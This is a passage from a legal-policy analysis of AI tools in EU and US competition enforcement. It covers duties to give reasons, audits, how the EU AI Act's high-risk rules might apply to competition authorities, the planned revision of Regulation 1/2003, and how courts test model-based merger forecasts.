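A successful challenge may still come too late to save a merger. UPS got its final judgment six years after the prohibition, when its rival FedEx had owned TNT for more than two years. In 2022 the General Court rejected UPS's claim for €1.7 billion in damages because it found no sufficient causal link between the failure to disclose the model and the loss.

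### Old principles and new safeguards

Galetta and Hofmann believe that the existing principles of good administration can keep automated decisions accountable. An agency has to investigate carefully, hear the parties, open its file and give reasons, whatever technology it uses. In their view, however, agencies have to change how they keep records. A system should tag information so that officials can trace it from its source to the decision, and the record should reveal any tampering.

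Schrepel is less confident that the law is ready. In his 2026 article for Wolters Kluwer, he argues that the rules were written for investigators who request documents, read them and draw inferences that a court can retrace. Regulation 1/2003, which governs EU cartel and abuse cases, lets the Commission request information that is "necessary" for an investigation. AI tools work best with large, continuous flows of data, but the rules don't equip agencies to collect such data or specify precisely what companies can refuse to provide. He adds that courts developed the case law on the duty to give reasons without anticipating analysis by machines, and that they may annul decisions once they examine how agencies produced the evidence.

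Galetta and Hofmann rely on judges to demand more detailed reasons when agencies use AI. Schrepel complains that nobody has worked out what judges should demand, so the two positions are closer than they look. The UPS case supports Galetta and Hofmann, because judges applied an old right to an economic model without new legislation. But the challenge required a company that could afford years of litigation. The principles also do little for people who aren't parties to a decision. If a screen flags a company and officials then clear it, the company gets no hearing and no access to the file. If the Commission cleared the bed merger, hospitals could read the published reasons but would have no general right to inspect the file.

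Agencies could adopt further safeguards without waiting for the courts. *Algorithmic Governance in Computational Antitrust* (Mattiuzzo and Machado, 2022) separates ordinary automation from machine learning. An agency can disclose every rule that ordinary automation follows. Brazil's Supreme Court, for example, assigns cases to judges with a program that follows its written regulations. After doubts arose about the program, the court had researchers at the University of Brasília audit it. They found no substantial problems but recommended more openness and better documentation.

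A state court in Minas Gerais uses machine learning to group similar appeals. Even a complete list of its variables might explain little, because the program can change how it measures similarity as it receives new data. For such systems, Mattiuzzo and Machado favour explanation, meaning an understandable account of how the inputs led to a particular result. They also discuss proposals by Danielle Citron, an American law professor, that agencies keep audit trails, let independent experts test their systems, and hold hearings at which officials justify automated decisions.

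An explanation helps a company that has already received a decision, while an audit can also protect companies that never learn a program scored them, because the auditor can examine all the results.

An impact assessment, done before an agency uses a tool, can reveal that the tool applies a test with no basis in the law. Mattiuzzo and Machado mention a proposed method for detecting harmful acquisitions that treats a market as a network of companies and could give different results from the usual measures of market concentration. They argue that an agency would first have to adopt such a theory openly, for instance in guidelines or legislation. If the 6% forecast relied on a theory of harm that is not in the merger guidelines, the bed makers could fairly object that they could not have anticipated it.

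### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that can make a stand-alone system high-risk. Competition enforcement isn't on the list. Schrepel writes that the text leaves questions open about enforcement agencies that use AI against private parties. The two listed categories that might cover such use are law enforcement and the administration of justice.

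Law enforcement in the AI Act concerns criminal offences. Regulation 1/2003 states that the Commission's fines are not of a criminal law nature, and a merger that needs approval isn't an offence at all, so the Commission's tools in the bed case probably fall outside this category. A recital of the Act also says that systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities are not high-risk law enforcement systems. It doesn't mention competition authorities, but the comparison is natural. A fined company could reply that the European Court of Human Rights has treated a large competition fine as criminal for fair trial purposes. That reply is fairly weak because the Act has its own definition of law enforcement.

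Ireland may be different because its competition authority investigates cartels as crimes. If it used an AI tool to evaluate the reliability of evidence in such an investigation, the tool would probably be high-risk. A screen that scores only companies' bids probably would not be, since the other law enforcement entries mostly concern assessments of individual people.

The justice category covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. A tool that drafts merger decisions does this kind of work, but the Commission is not a judicial authority. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that Spain's competition authority is not a court that can refer questions to it. That test had a different purpose, but the result suggests that an authority doesn't become a court just by deciding cases. In Austria, the competition authority has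 to ask the Cartel Court to impose fines, so the same drafting tool could be high-risk when the judges use it but not when the authority does.

Even a use on the list can be exempt if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can qualify if it performs only a preparatory task, such as indexing, searching or translating documents. A program that ranks documents seems to fit, although it strongly influences what officials read. A program that applies the merger test to the facts would be much harder to describe as preparatory. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. The provider assesses whether its own system qualifies and must document its reasoning.

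Overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most of the systems on the list. These duties do not directly require an agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors, and earlier experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

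The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Galetta and Hofmann saw promise in a draft list of what the logs must contain, including the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. In the final Act, that list applies only to certain systems that identify people by biometric data.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain adverse decisions a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in them. It is uncertain whether a company could use this right, and the bed makers would first have to show that the Commission's tool was high-risk.

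The duties for uses on the Annex III list were due to apply from August 2026. On 7 May 2026 the Council of the EU and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them, and the change became law in July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including any high-risk tool at a competition authority. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, which may matter to the bed makers if AI controls a safety function in their beds.

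### Plans to revise Regulation 1/2003

The European Commission agrees that its procedures for cartel and abuse cases are out of date. Its *EU Antitrust procedural rules* describes them as designed for paper-based investigations. In July 2025, the Commission asked for views on a revision in *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025). The options include powers to order companies to preserve data, to inspect business records wherever they are stored, and to summon people for questioning.

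The consultation document doesn't mention AI, but its proposals on access to the file could affect how companies examine the Commission's use of it. The Commission and the parties spend a lot of time arguing over which passages are confidential. After the statement of objections, both options would let a limited number of a company's outside advisers see all the accessible documents, including confidential ones. One option would also give the company itself non-confidential versions of the documents that the statement mentions. The advisers could request others for their client if these were indispensable to its defence.

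Outside experts with this access could test a model on rivals' confidential sales data without revealing the data to their client. But they might not notice that two versions of the same bed appear in the data as competing products, which a sales manager would see immediately. The options would also not require the Commission to keep its own prompts or search results, because the preservation orders they propose are an investigative power.

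Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) reports that 73 companies, law firms, associations and others responded to the consultation. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and expected member states to agree on it from 2027. No proposal appears to have become public by early December 2026. If one is adopted, it won't directly change the bed makers' rights, because a separate regulation covers mergers.

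### The same forecast in an American court

In the United States, the Antitrust Division would have to show a federal judge that the merger may substantially lessen competition, and an expert would normally present the 6% forecast. Federal rules require the expert to hand over a report with their opinions, the basis for them and the data they considered, and the companies' lawyers can question the expert under oath before the trial. The judge should admit the testimony only if the Division shows that it more likely than not results from reliable methods applied reliably. In August 2025 the federal judiciary sought public comment on a draft rule that would apply the same standard to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert.

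AT&T challenged an economic model in court when the government sued to block its takeover of Time Warner. The government's economist, Carl Shapiro, had used the model to predict that the merger would raise television subscribers' bills. AT&T's lawyers attacked the model's inputs, and in June 2018 the judge found that the evidence didn't adequately support them and refused to block the merger. The ruling came about seven months after the government sued, whereas UPS waited four years for its first judgment.

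American companies may learn much less about tools that the government uses only to prepare its case. ComplexDiscovery expects companies to ask how such tools work, but it cites no ruling that ordered the Division to answer. The Division could argue that prompts and rankings are lawyers' work product, which US rules largely protect from disclosure. EU law similarly protects the Commission's internal documents.

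The two systems differ more in what happens if nobody can show that the forecast is reliable. An American judge can exclude it, and if the remaining evidence is too weak, the Division loses and the merger can go ahead. The Commission also has to show that harm is more likely than not, but its prohibition generally stays in force while the bed makers challenge it.
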